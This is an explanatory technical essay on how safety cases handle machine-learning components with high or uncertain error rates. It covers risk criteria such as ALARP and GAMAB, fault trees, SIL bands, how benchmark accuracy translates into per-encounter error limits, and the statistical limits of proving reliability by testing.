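# How safety cases treat AI components with high or uncertain failure rates

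## Safety cases, failure rates and what machine learning changes

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. In many industries, a regulator must accept the case before the system can go into service. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. It stresses that engineers develop the case from the start of design to decommissioning.

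Safety cases developed around components that fail rarely, at rates engineers have measured, or that fail because of a design mistake. Machine-learning components, whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to example data, match neither description. They make mistakes routinely, often at a rate nobody knows precisely.

### The parts of a safety case

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "this car stops within 40 metres". Evidence is anything that supports the claim, such as test results, analyses and inspection records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and the context is the conditions under which the claim should hold, such as the speed and the state of the road. The claim at the top of a case is usually too broad to test directly, so engineers split it into narrower claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support. *Toward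 a Harmonized Approach* (2025) describes this process for automated vehicles.

Many engineers draw a safety case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. Claims appear as rectangles and context as rounded rectangles. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) explains that a hollow diamond under a claim marks a line of argument that still needs work.

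Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign. A camera feeds images to a neural network, which looks for the sign in each one. A fragment of a safety case for this component could have three steps:

1. The claim is that the component overlooks a No Entry sign on fewer than 2 in 10,000 taxi operations.
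2. The argument is that the component reports a sign whenever the network finds it in at least six of twelve successive images. It can therefore miss the sign several times and still report it. If the network misses at most one image in ten, seven misses in twelve are rare enough to satisfy the claim.
3. The evidence would be tests, on images that the network has not seen before, in which it misses the sign at most one time in ten.

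The context includes a working camera, a taxiing speed of no more than 30 knots and an airport without other objects that look like the sign. The weak point is in the second step, where the calculation treats the twelve images as independent. Pai accepts that consecutive video frames are not independent, since a network that misses the sign in one frame will probably miss it in the next. Pai therefore uses the calculation only to set the requirement and leaves verification to tests on realistic sequences. A reviewer who looked only at the miss rate per image would not find this problem. Feakins and colleagues make a related complaint about a published safety case for a general-purpose AI system, which attaches evidence directly to the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without explaining why that evidence would establish the claim.

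"Acceptably safe" needs its own criterion. In British law and practice, the usual one is that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means that the money, time or trouble needed to reduce it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

### Errors, failures, hazards and harm

Safety engineers distinguish between error, failure, hazard, harm and risk, although Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, warns that standards do not define these terms consistently. In the runway example, an error is a single wrong output, such as the network missing the sign in one image. A failure occurs when the component does not do what the system needs from it, so that no warning reaches the crew. A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm, here an aircraft rolling towards a closed area without its crew knowing. Harm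 is the collision that may follow. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

*Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (2020), a paper on highly automated driving, points out that not every neural network error leads to a failure of the vehicle. Whether an error is hazardous can depend on distance alone. *The missing link* (2021) gives the example of a car that the detector overlooks, which may be hazardous if the car is close but harmless if it is far away. Benchmark scores count errors, so a safety case that starts from such a score still has to establish how many of those errors could cause harm.

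Whether an event counts as an error or a failure also depends on which component an engineer assesses. If it is the network alone, each missed image is already a failure, and Pai computes a failure probability for the network on that basis. A failure rate therefore means little unless it states the unit (per image, per taxi operation, per hour) and what fails.

A system can also cause harm while doing exactly what its specification requires. Khlaaf therefore objects to the common practice in AI research of equating safety with a system doing what its makers intended.

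### How conventional cases treat components

Random hardware failures come from wear and other physical damage, and they occur unpredictably. Systematic failures come from mistakes in specification or design, and they recur whenever the conditions that trigger them return. The ILO Encyclopaedia, the International Labour Organization's reference work on workplace safety, lists triggers such as a particular combination of inputs, an environmental condition or incorrect data from a sensor.

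Engineers can run many copies of a hardware component, such as a relay, count the breakdowns and use the resulting failure rate in a calculation for the whole system. In civil aviation, the allowable probability of a failure is lower when its consequences are more severe. In Pai's example, it is 10⁻³ per flight hour for a failure with minor effects, such as a slight increase in the crew's workload.

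Aviation's software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities. A program does not wear out, and a bug in one copy is a bug in every copy. The guidelines instead require rigorous development: the worse the consequences of a failure, the more thoroughly developers must look for mistakes and correct them.

IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), from 1, the least demanding, to 4. To claim a level, a safety function must meet a limit on dangerous hardware failures, a minimum level of redundancy and requirements on design quality. The unit of the failure limit depends on how often the function has to act. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) puts the boundary at one demand a year. The limit is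 a probability of failure on each demand for functions needed no more often than that, and a probability of dangerous failure per hour for those needed more often or continuously.

| SIL | Low demand: average probability of failure on demand | High demand or continuous use: probability of dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | ≥ 10⁻⁵ to < 10⁻⁴ | ≥ 10⁻⁹ to < 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | ≥ 10⁻⁴ to < 10⁻³ | ≥ 10⁻⁸ to < 10⁻⁷ |
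| 2 | ≥ 10⁻³ to < 10⁻² | ≥ 10⁻⁷ to < 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | ≥ 10⁻² to < 10⁻¹ | ≥ 10⁻⁶ to < 10⁻⁵ |

At the upper end of SIL 3 in continuous use, a single device would run for about 1,140 years between dangerous failures. These bands come from the standard's second edition, published in 2010. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date of the third edition.

Image classifiers have error rates far above such figures. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) puts the error rate of the best networks at about 0.01 per image on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, even when an answer counts as correct if the right label is among the network's top five. At that rate, a classifier processing ten camera images a second would give about 360 wrong answers an hour, whereas SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure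 in 100,000 hours. This comparison overstates the danger, since many wrong answers do no harm and, as Goldman and Tsotsos acknowledge, other parts of a car may catch some of the rest. But the first rate is more than thirty million times the second, and a safety case has to account for the whole gap.

### What machine learning changes

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) is an early account of the problem and is still sound. It examines which requirements of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, a machine-learning component could meet. The standard lists 75 software development techniques, 34 of which apply to individual software units. About 40 percent of those 34 make no sense for a trained model. For instance, a rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no counterpart in a neural network.

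A deeper difficulty is that the standard assumes developers can completely describe what each component should do and then check the component against that description. Nobody can write such a description for "recognise a pedestrian". Salay and colleagues suggest partial descriptions, for instance that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, which would rule out some false detections. Most of the meaning still has to come from the training examples, and any set of examples is incomplete. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, attribute part of the problem to systems working in what they call an open context, such as a public road, where conditions arise that no designer thought to list. Without a full specification, a team can follow every prescribed step and still be unable to check that the result is correct.

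Even a rigorously developed neural network that has learned just as its developers hoped will get some inputs wrong. These errors differ from bugs in conventional software, which somebody could in principle find and repair. Salay and colleagues conclude that designers must assume the network will fail from time to time.

These errors are systematic in the strict sense. Once training has ended, Pai points out, the network is a fixed function, and the same image always produces the same answer. Pai nevertheless assigns the network a failure probability, on the ground that chance enters through the inputs:

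P(failure) = Σ w(x) · p(x)

The sum runs over all possible inputs x. The term w(x) is 1 if the network gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. The operational profile, p(x), is the probability that x occurs in use.

Khlaaf rejects this approach. She argues that measuring software safety with methods made for random failures is technically infeasible and draws attention away from the design faults that cause software to fail. She is right that a failure probability doesn't reveal the cause. But when a component has no complete specification and its error rate never reaches zero, a safety case has little else to rely on, and the formula at least shows what the probability depends on. The failure rate depends on both the network and its surroundings. Using the runway detector at another airport changes p(x), and therefore the failure rate, even though the network is the same.

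Developers never know p(x) in full. They estimate the failure rate from test data, and the estimate holds only to the extent that those data resemble the inputs the component receives in use. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, attribute many failures to differences between the training data and the data in operation. Salay and colleagues note that dangerous situations are rare, so even a representative set of examples may contain too few of them.

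Goldman and Tsotsos take the objection furthest. Statistical theory gives firm guarantees for random samples, but most image collections are not random, because their makers choose some categories and fill each one from search engines or with a camera. Goldman and Tsotsos cite experiments in which classifiers did much worse on new test sets, even though researchers had assembled these by the same procedure as the originals. They conclude that testing on withheld images has little statistical foundation, which seems too sweeping. Even they accept that a hospital that collects every X-ray it takes in a year has something like a random sample of its X-rays, provided these change little from year to year. Their objection is much harder to answer for a car on public roads.

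Errors also cluster in particular conditions. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020) compares the error rate within a group of similar images with the rate over the whole test set, and illustrates this with a traffic-light detector whose error rate is 20 percent higher in rain and low light. Suppose a detector errs on 1 percent of all images but on 15 percent of those taken on rainy evenings, which make up 5 percent of the total. Its error rate in all other conditions is then about 0.26 percent, so the average describes neither situation. If this were the runway detector, its average would be far below the permitted one miss in ten, but it would exceed that limit on rainy evenings.

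### High rates and unknown rates

A component's failure rate can be both high and accurately known. Pai's network may miss one image in ten. Pai calculates that about 26,000 independent and representative test images would be enough to measure its error rate to within 1.2 percentage points, with at most one chance in a thousand of being further off. More data would add little, because the safety case has to show that the system is safe even though the component errs this often. The argument is therefore mostly about design: which errors matter, what catches them, and how many must coincide before anyone is in danger.

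An unknown failure rate is a different problem from a high one. A detector that has made no mistakes in 1,000 trials may have a true error rate of one in a million or one in a thousand, since even a detector with the higher rate would get through 1,000 independent trials without a mistake about 37 percent of the time. The safety case therefore has to state both the rate it claims and how much confidence the evidence justifies in that claim.

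Measures that help with a high failure rate may not help with an uncertain one, and vice versa. More testing of a detector that misses a tenth of its images will confirm that rate without lowering it. A six-of-twelve rule designed for a miss rate of one in ten gives no assurance about a network whose miss rate is unknown. Many real components have both problems, with a known average failure rate but an unknown rate in conditions that the testers never encountered. Rueß and Burton also point to conditions that cannot be known at design time, for which no test can supply a failure rate in advance.

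### The moves open to a safety case

The most direct argument is that the component's failure rate is low enough for its intended use. This argument requires an error limit, a great deal of testing and statistical inference, and it works best where the limit is lenient. Salay and colleagues thought it unlikely that more or better training data alone would ever reduce the error rate enough for the most critical functions in a car.

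They recommended designs that limit the effects of an error. Engineers can run two pedestrian recognisers, with different models and different training data, and treat disagreement between them as a possible failure. They can also let the network choose only among actions already known to be safe. These designs suit a network whose failure rate is known to be high. They also help when the rate is unknown, as long as the safeguard does not fail on the same occasions as the network.

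A safety case can rest partly on a comparison with whatever the system replaces or supplements. In Pai's example, the pilots already look out for No Entry signs, and the warning gives extra protection if they become distracted. If the system misses a sign, the crew is no worse off than without the system, provided that the pilots have not stopped looking. This is partly why a missing warning counts as a failure of only minor severity.

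Developers can also keep checking the component while it is in use. Pai notes that the miss rate may change over the long run as the inputs drift. Arshadizadeh and colleagues build on SafeML, a technique that looks for such shifts while the system is running and uses them to assign a confidence level to the network's output. These checks are most relevant when the failure rate is unknown, because operation supplies the data that testing lacked. However, the system could harm people before those data accumulate, so the safety case still needs an argument that covers the first day of service.

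## Turning a tolerable risk into an error limit for the AI component

To argue that an AI component fails rarely enough, engineers first need to set a limit on how often it may fail. They start by deciding how much risk the whole system may pose. They then identify the hazards through which the system could cause harm, trace each hazard back to the failures that could produce it, and give each failure a share of the permitted risk. The AI component's share is its error limit.

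### Choosing an acceptance criterion

ALARP, the British rule that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable, is one of several risk criteria that apply to the whole system. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes some others. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, a principle known as GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "at least as good overall"). The US Food and Drug Administration similarly requires makers of medical devices to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) requires that a new system not significantly increase the risk to the group of people with the lowest natural death rate.

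The criteria require different data. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews those listed in ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise from the limits of a system's design even when nothing is broken. MEM requires mortality statistics, GAMAB requires the criteria that established systems meet, and ALARP requires a study of which further safety measures are feasible. The standard also lists positive risk balance, under which automation has to prevent more harm than it causes.

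An invented example shows how to turn such a criterion into a number. A driverless vehicle carries materials around a building site and could hit a worker who steps into its path. Suppose the operator applies MEM and decides that this hazard may add at most one death a year per 100,000 workers. For a worker who spends 2,000 hours a year near the vehicle, that is 5 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour. With 20 such workers on the site, the vehicle may cause at most 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. If one collision in ten is fatal, it may hit someone at most 10⁻⁶ times per hour, or once in a million hours.

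Under ALARP, the operator could not stop there. At 10⁻⁶ collisions per hour, a vehicle that runs for 20,000 hours over its life has a 2 percent chance of hitting someone. A second sensor that halved this chance would prevent 0.01 collisions per vehicle. If the sensor cost £500, that would be £50,000 per collision prevented, or £500,000 per death prevented if one collision in ten is fatal, which the operator could hardly call grossly disproportionate. If it cost £50,000, the operator would have a reasonable case for leaving it out. The tolerable risk under ALARP therefore depends partly on the price of sensors and may fall as they get cheaper.

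Dong and colleagues consider average human performance a promising benchmark for many systems that use machine learning. Betschinske and colleagues work through an example of this kind from ISO 21448. An automatic emergency brake can cause a rear-end collision if it brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, so the example requires such braking to be no more frequent than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. The analyst divides the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions to get the average distance between collisions. The example uses a high estimate of the distance and a low estimate of the collisions, which sets the human benchmark as high as the statistics allow, and an optional safety factor tightens the criterion further. The criterion is also cautious because not every needless stop ends in a collision. But showing that a system meets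 a stricter criterion takes more testing.

### Tracing a hazard to the component

Dong and colleagues carried out the next steps for an autonomous underwater vehicle, which they tested in simulation. The vehicle inspects equipment such as pipelines and power cables, follows a series of waypoints and then docks. A neural network recognises six kinds of object in the camera images, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the docking cage.

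The team began with properties that the mission should have: the vehicle inspects every asset it is supposed to, collides with nothing, keeps a safe distance from the assets and docks reliably. They then used a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, to look for ways the mission could violate these properties. In a HAZOP, a group of experts goes through a design piece by piece and applies a list of guide words to each. For the data passed from the object detector to the path planner, the guide words included "too late", "wrong value" and "no value".

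A misclassified object could produce a wrong value. The experts listed erratic navigation, an unsafe distance to an asset, a collision and a failed inspection as possible consequences. As countermeasures, they listed acoustic guidance, a rule that the vehicle keeps its maximum safe distance when it is uncertain, and a minimum reliability for the classifier on critical objects, which introduces the need for an error limit.

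A HAZOP table is hard to calculate with, because one deviation may have several causes and several consequences. Dong and colleagues therefore wrote out chains of events, each leading from one cause to one consequence, and combined them into a fault tree, a diagram with the harmful outcome at the top and component failures at the bottom. An OR gate joins failures when any one of them is enough to cause the event above, and their probabilities roughly add up. An AND gate joins failures that must all happen together to cause it, and their probabilities multiply if the failures are independent. In the underwater case, the top event was the loss of a safe distance, and one branch started with the misclassification of an asset.

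Engineers can calculate upwards from known failure rates to the top event, or downwards from a limit on the top event to limits for the components. The downward calculation has many solutions, since a stricter limit on one component allows a looser limit on another. Dong and colleagues recommend trying different divisions and checking how sensitive the result is to each, to find the most practical one. If the network cannot meet its limit, the developers retrain it or change another part of the system, then repeat the calculation.

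For the underwater vehicle, they never reached that stage. They wanted to base the limit for the top event on the performance of human divers and remote operators, but expected a lack of data on either to prevent this, and they set no numerical target. They estimated how often the network misclassifies an object, but had no limit to compare the result with. They advise manufacturers and operators to start collecting data on human performance. The same gap will appear wherever automation takes over a job whose risks nobody has measured.

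### The limit for the site vehicle

The site vehicle has a limit for its top event, so the calculation can go further. Suppose that it meets a person in its path once per 100 hours, and that its limit for each hazard is 10⁻⁶ harmful events per hour. These figures are as illustrative as the earlier ones. The permitted probability of failing to stop in any one encounter is then

10⁻⁶ per hour ÷ 10⁻² encounters per hour = 10⁻⁴ per encounter.

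The vehicle's detector misses the person in 1% of encounters, which is 100 times the error limit. Without any other safeguard, the vehicle would hit someone every 10,000 hours on average. A fleet of ten vehicles, each running for 2,000 hours a year, would have a collision about every six months.

This calculation assigns the whole limit to the detector. A complete fault tree would also include brake failures and planner mistakes as reasons the vehicle might not stop. An OR gate would join these causes with detector errors, so the detector's share of the limit would be smaller than 10⁻⁴.

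Another simplification errs in the opposite direction, because it assumes that every failure to stop harms someone. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the method behind BMW's first car that lets the driver look away from the road, and they calculate risk as a product of four factors:

injuries per hour = situations per hour × P(the system reacts wrongly) × P(collision, given the wrong reaction) × P(injury, given the collision).

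If workers jumped out of the way half the time, the site vehicle's limit would double to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter. The operator could claim the higher limit only with evidence about how workers react.

The number of encounters matters just as much. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers from the French aviation, rail and car industries, gives the example of a system that fails to recognise one obstacle in a thousand. It fails 0.06 times per hour in a city, where it has to recognise an obstacle every minute, and 0.001 times per hour in the countryside, where it has to recognise one an hour. An operator can therefore loosen the error limit on a detector by reducing the number of encounters. If fenced walkways halved the number of people who step in front of the site vehicle, the vehicle could fail to stop in twice as large a share of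 the remaining encounters at the same risk.

Some hazards have no separate encounters to count. For example, a car following a lorry in a traffic jam could brake too little at any moment. For these hazards, Werling and colleagues replace the first two factors with the share of driving time the car spends in the situation and the rate of wrong behaviour per hour. The component then has an hourly error limit, much as IEC 61508 has one scale for functions that rarely have to act and another for those in continuous use.

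### Why benchmark accuracy is a different number

Developers usually report a detector's error rate per image, whereas the site vehicle's limit is per encounter. The per-image rate alone does not determine the per-encounter rate, which also depends on how correlated the misses are. Suppose the camera takes ten images of a person while the vehicle can still stop, and the detector misses the person in 10 percent of images. The vehicle fails to stop only if the detector misses the person in all ten. If the misses are independent, the probability of this is 0.1¹⁰, or 10⁻¹⁰, a million times below the limit. If they are fully correlated, so that the detector finds the person in either every image or none, it is 10⁻¹, a thousand times above the limit.

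The assumed rate of 10⁻² per encounter lies between these extremes. It could arise if the detector misses the person in every image in 1 percent of encounters, perhaps because the person is crouching in dark clothing, and misses about 9 percent of images independently in the rest. The average is still 10 percent per image, but nearly every failure to stop comes from that 1 percent of encounters. Better training might reduce the misses in the other encounters from 9 percent of images to 1 percent. The error rate per image would then fall from 10 percent to about 2 percent, but the vehicle would hit about as many people as before.

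Delseny and colleagues do not address this problem in their conversion. They multiply a model's error rate per image by the number of obstacles per hour, as though the camera took only one image of each obstacle. Dong and colleagues avoid the problem by counting only one image per object, the one in which it first appears. This lets them treat the inputs as independent, as their statistics require. However, the resulting figure does not cover later images, in which the detector may find an object it first missed or lose one it had found.

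Werling and colleagues count encounters. In one of their examples, a sensor fails if it does not detect a pedestrian early enough for the car to stop. Counting encounters suits a fault tree better, because the tree contains events of this kind. It also makes data scarcer, since each encounter yields one result however many images the camera takes.

The detector also has to do more than recognise a person. Dong and colleagues divide object detection into classifying the object, locating it, doing so in time, and tracking it, but they develop a numerical argument only for classification. The site vehicle's 10⁻⁴ has to cover all four functions, since a worker in the vehicle's path is still in danger if the detector recognises them but places them two metres to one side of it.

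Accuracy scores can also make a detector look more dangerous than it is, because they include harmless errors. Dong and colleagues give the example of a traffic-light classifier. Labelling a red light as green is dangerous, while the opposite mistake only affects performance. Their safety argument for object detection counts only misclassifications that matter for safety. If a classifier gets 2 percent of lights wrong and one in twenty of these errors labels red as green, the rate that belongs in the fault tree is 0.1 percent. A classifier that gets only 1 percent wrong, but always by labelling red as green, would be ten times as dangerous despite its better score.

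Delseny and colleagues make a similar distinction for pedestrian detection. They rate a missed pedestrian as "catastrophic" and a false detection, which could make the car brake abruptly for no reason, as "major", a less severe rating. The two errors therefore need separate limits. The usual training methods don't distinguish between them, because the loss function, the measure of error that training minimises, usually ignores how an error affects safety.

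One proposal is to assign an amount of harm to each possible mistake in its context and judge a model by its expected harm. This would at least bring the training objective closer to the safety objective. Delseny and colleagues point out, however, that aviation standards define risk by both severity and frequency. An average can hide the difference between the two, because a thousand minor jolts could count as much as one serious injury. A safety case still has to show that the serious injury is rare enough.

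Some errors also vary in severity. A car that detects an obstacle slightly too late may still brake enough to turn a serious crash into a minor one, or to avoid the crash if it was moving slowly. Werling and colleagues therefore record the distance at which each sensor detects an object instead of using a simple pass mark. They argue that a pass mark would count every late detection as a total failure and make the calculated risk much too high.

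The usual benchmark for object detectors makes the conversion even harder. Mean average precision combines missed objects and false detections over a range of confidence thresholds and averages the results across types of object. The detector in the underwater vehicle scored about 0.92 on test images, but nobody could work out from that score alone what share of objects it missed. The average also hides large differences between types, from 0.99 for gas tanks to 0.84 for oil barrels. If hitting an oil barrel is the worst hazard of the mission, the high score for gas tanks raises the average without reducing that risk.

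### Error rates above, near and below the acceptable risk

Once the error rate and the limit are in the same unit, developers can compare them. Delseny and colleagues distinguish three cases in a part of the white paper they describe as work in progress. They compare the model's own uncertainty (the errors it makes even when its developers have done everything correctly) with the system's acceptable risk. They also consider engineering faults, such as mistakes in specification or coding, which existing standards are designed to reduce. The middle column of the table applies the cases to the site vehicle, which has a miss rate of 10⁻² and a limit of 10⁻⁶ collisions per hour.

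| Model's uncertainty compared with the acceptable risk | Site vehicle, if it meets a person | What the white paper concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Well above | Once in 100 hours: 10⁻⁴ collisions per hour | Reducing engineering faults cannot make the system safe. It needs a safeguard, independent of the model, that filters out the model's errors. |
| About the same | Once in 10,000 hours: 10⁻⁶ collisions per hour | The model's errors and engineering faults together must stay within the acceptable risk. Developers must follow the standards, and an error of the model may then lead directly to the hazard. |
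| Well below | Once in 1,000,000 hours: 10⁻⁸ collisions per hour | Engineering faults dominate the risk, so developers need only apply the existing standards. |

The same detector can fall into any of the three cases, depending on where it is used. On the original site, its failure rate is well above what the acceptable risk allows. To reduce failures to stop from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ per encounter, an independent safeguard would have to catch 99 of every 100 people the detector misses. The fault tree would combine the detector's and the safeguard's failures with an AND gate.

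Other rules may forbid a design in which a model error leads directly to the hazard, even if the design meets the numerical risk limit. Delseny and colleagues mention that regulations for large passenger aircraft allow the loss of a highly critical function, such as flight control, no more than 10⁻⁹ times per hour, and require that no single failure cause such a loss. A component that met the numerical limit by itself would still need a backup.

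The white paper dismisses engineering standards too quickly where the model's uncertainty is well above the acceptable risk. It calls reducing engineering faults "not relevant" there, because the model's own errors would exceed the limit anyway. But developers still have to prevent faults that would make the model useless, because the safeguard keeps the risk within the limit only if the model's error rate is no higher than they expected. If a software fault froze the camera image, for example, the detector could miss every person. A safeguard that catches 99 in 100 misses would then let the vehicle hit someone in 1 in 100 encounters, which is 100 times the limit.

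The cases also depend on developers knowing the model's error rate. If it could plausibly be anywhere between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² per encounter, the site vehicle might belong in any row but the last. The cautious choice is to treat the detector as if it were well above the acceptable risk, and to add the safeguard and keep it until testing justifies less protection.

### When no limit reaches the component

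Werling and colleagues argue that the car industry's standards leave a gap in this derivation. Under ISO 21448, developers of highly automated cars are supposed to break a risk limit for the whole vehicle down into requirements they can verify for each component, but the standard is vague about how. ISO/PAS 8800, the industry's guidance on AI, assumes they have already done so. Werling and colleagues say this assumption doesn't hold for Level 3 systems, which drive by themselves while the driver attends to something else but is ready to take over on request.

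The difficulty is less serious when a human is driving. Werling and colleagues describe a lane-keeping assistant that could steer the car off the road. A simple limiter, which has to meet the strictest integrity level, prevents steering movements too violent for any driver to correct. The driver can correct the gentler movements that remain, so the assistant as a whole might be allowed one failure to keep the lane every 1,000 hours. A Level 3 system cannot rely on the driver in this way. Every component that helps detect and react to a dangerous situation therefore has to meet demanding requirements, which perception cannot meet with certainty.

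They do not regard the breakdown as impossible. Their answer is to make it separately for each hazardous situation and then to check the result from the bottom up. Developers begin with a limit for the whole vehicle, based on the injury rates of human drivers, and reserve a provisional part of it for each situation. They can respond to a situation in three ways, which Werling and colleagues illustrate with simplified figures that are not BMW's own:

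- They can accept the risk. A tree that falls between the car and the vehicle in front would cause about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ severe injuries per hour even if the car never reacted, and this is small enough to need no countermeasure.
- They can change the product. If automatic lane changes would require an unrealistically low failure rate from the planned sensors, the developers leave the function out.
- They can set a requirement. Once every 50 hours, the vehicle in front steers around another that has stopped partly in the lane. If the car did nothing, it would always crash, and one crash in ten would be fatal. With a budget of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour for this situation, the car may fail to react in at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ of such encounters.

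No single sensor is likely to meet that last figure, so the proposed design uses a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The car brakes when at least two of them detect an obstacle. If the three failed independently and equally often, each could miss about 4 in 10,000 obstacles and the car would still meet its limit. The limit for each sensor is about 800 times more lenient than the limit for the whole car because of the
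 system around it. This leniency depends heavily on the sensors failing independently. Conditions that made all three miss an obstacle in one encounter in a million would by themselves cause twice as many failures as the car's limit permits.

The developers then measure how well each part performs and how its performance varies with factors such as weather and the movement of other vehicles. They feed these measurements into a stochastic simulation, which replays each situation many times with randomly drawn conditions and sensor errors. They then add up the resulting risk over all situations. If the total exceeds the limit for the vehicle, a sensitivity analysis shows which part they need to improve or where they need more data. They may also transfer some of the risk budget from one situation to another. A component can therefore fall short of its original specification, provided that the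 simulation includes the shortfall and the total risk remains acceptable.

This is a persuasive answer to the problem of the missing breakdown, particularly because it can represent errors that depend on shared conditions, which a simple fault tree handles badly. But it has two gaps. First, Werling and colleagues concede that they know of no method that can claim to find every hazardous situation, and a situation that nobody has listed gets no budget and is never simulated. Second, the simulation covers only the limits of perception and other functions. The framework leaves software bugs to the development process that ISO 26262 prescribes, so the calculated total omits them. If that total is already close to the limit, bugs could push the risk over it, which is why Delseny and colleagues want the combined risk from both kinds of fault to stay within the acceptable level.

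For the site vehicle, dividing the encounters by situation could change the design. Suppose that nine encounters in ten happen in daylight, when the detector misses one person in 1,000, and the rest happen after dark, when it misses about one in 11. The average miss rate is still 10⁻², but more than 90 percent of the misses happen in the dark. If the operator ran the vehicle only in daylight, and it still met a person once per 100 hours, the detector's miss rate would be ten times the limit instead of 100 times. The acceptance criterion might also have to change. Werling and colleagues warn that a limit based on human drivers may become stricter when developers restrict a system to easier conditions, because human drivers have fewer accidents in those conditions too.

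## Bounding the failure rate by testing

The site vehicle's detector is allowed to miss a person in at most one encounter in 10,000. To show by testing alone that it meets this limit, the operator has to run enough encounters that a worse detector would almost certainly have missed someone.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a detector misses a person with probability p in each encounter, independently of the others. The probability that it gets through n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean run, the operator can rule out any p that would have made such a run very unlikely. For confidence c, the number of encounters must satisfy

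(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − c, which gives n ≈ ln(1/(1 − c)) / p.

At 95 percent confidence, the logarithm is about 3, so the test needs roughly 3/p encounters. A limit of 10⁻² needs 299 encounters without a miss, and a limit of 10⁻⁴ needs about 30,000. Since the site vehicle meets a person once per 100 hours, 30,000 encounters would take 3 million hours of normal work. A fleet of ten vehicles, each running for 2,000 hours a year, would need 150 years. Raising the confidence to 99 percent has a smaller effect than lowering the limit, increasing the 30,000 encounters to about 46,000.

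Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 95 percent confidence in a limit on the failure rate means that a system exceeding the limit would have had at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test. This is different from a 95 percent probability that the rate is below the limit, which also depends on what the assessor believed before the test.

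The test rejects many good detectors too. A detector with a miss rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, half the limit, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a miss. A test that allows one miss needs about 47,000 encounters, and one that allows two needs about 63,000. The operator must choose one of these tests in advance, because extending a test after a miss makes a bad detector more likely to pass.

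A safeguard that catches 99 of every 100 misses would relax the detector's limit to 10⁻², which 299 encounters could support. But the operator would also have to show that the safeguard catches 99 percent of the people the detector misses. That takes 299 misses, and a detector that misses one person in 100 takes about 29,900 encounters to produce them. Testing the safeguard separately is much quicker, but then the operator has to argue that the safeguard and the detector do not fail together.

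### Very low failure rates

Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical testing could not establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. For a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the zero-failure bound requires 3 billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 340,000 years for a single copy. Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling failure rate as developers fix bugs, and found that these models did not remove the need for excessive testing.

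Littlewood and Strigini found a similar limit in the same year, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. The same paper points out that IEC 61508 most strongly recommends probabilistic testing for SIL 4 software, although the standard acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way. Demonstrating even the most lenient SIL 4 limit for continuous use, 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, would take 300 million hours without a failure. For SIL 1, 300,000 hours could be enough, which 35 copies could complete in a year. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that have scientific justification "relatively modest".

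In 2016, RAND, an American research organisation, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Its benchmark was the US death rate for 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour day and night would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

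At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Susan Paddock, a co-author of the study, said that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety (quoted in Fortune, 2016). This is true of deaths, but 10 million miles could support some conclusions about injuries. Driving that far without a reported injury would put the injury rate below 30 per 100 million miles, less than half the human rate. Waymo alone had driven more than 20 million miles by 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues.

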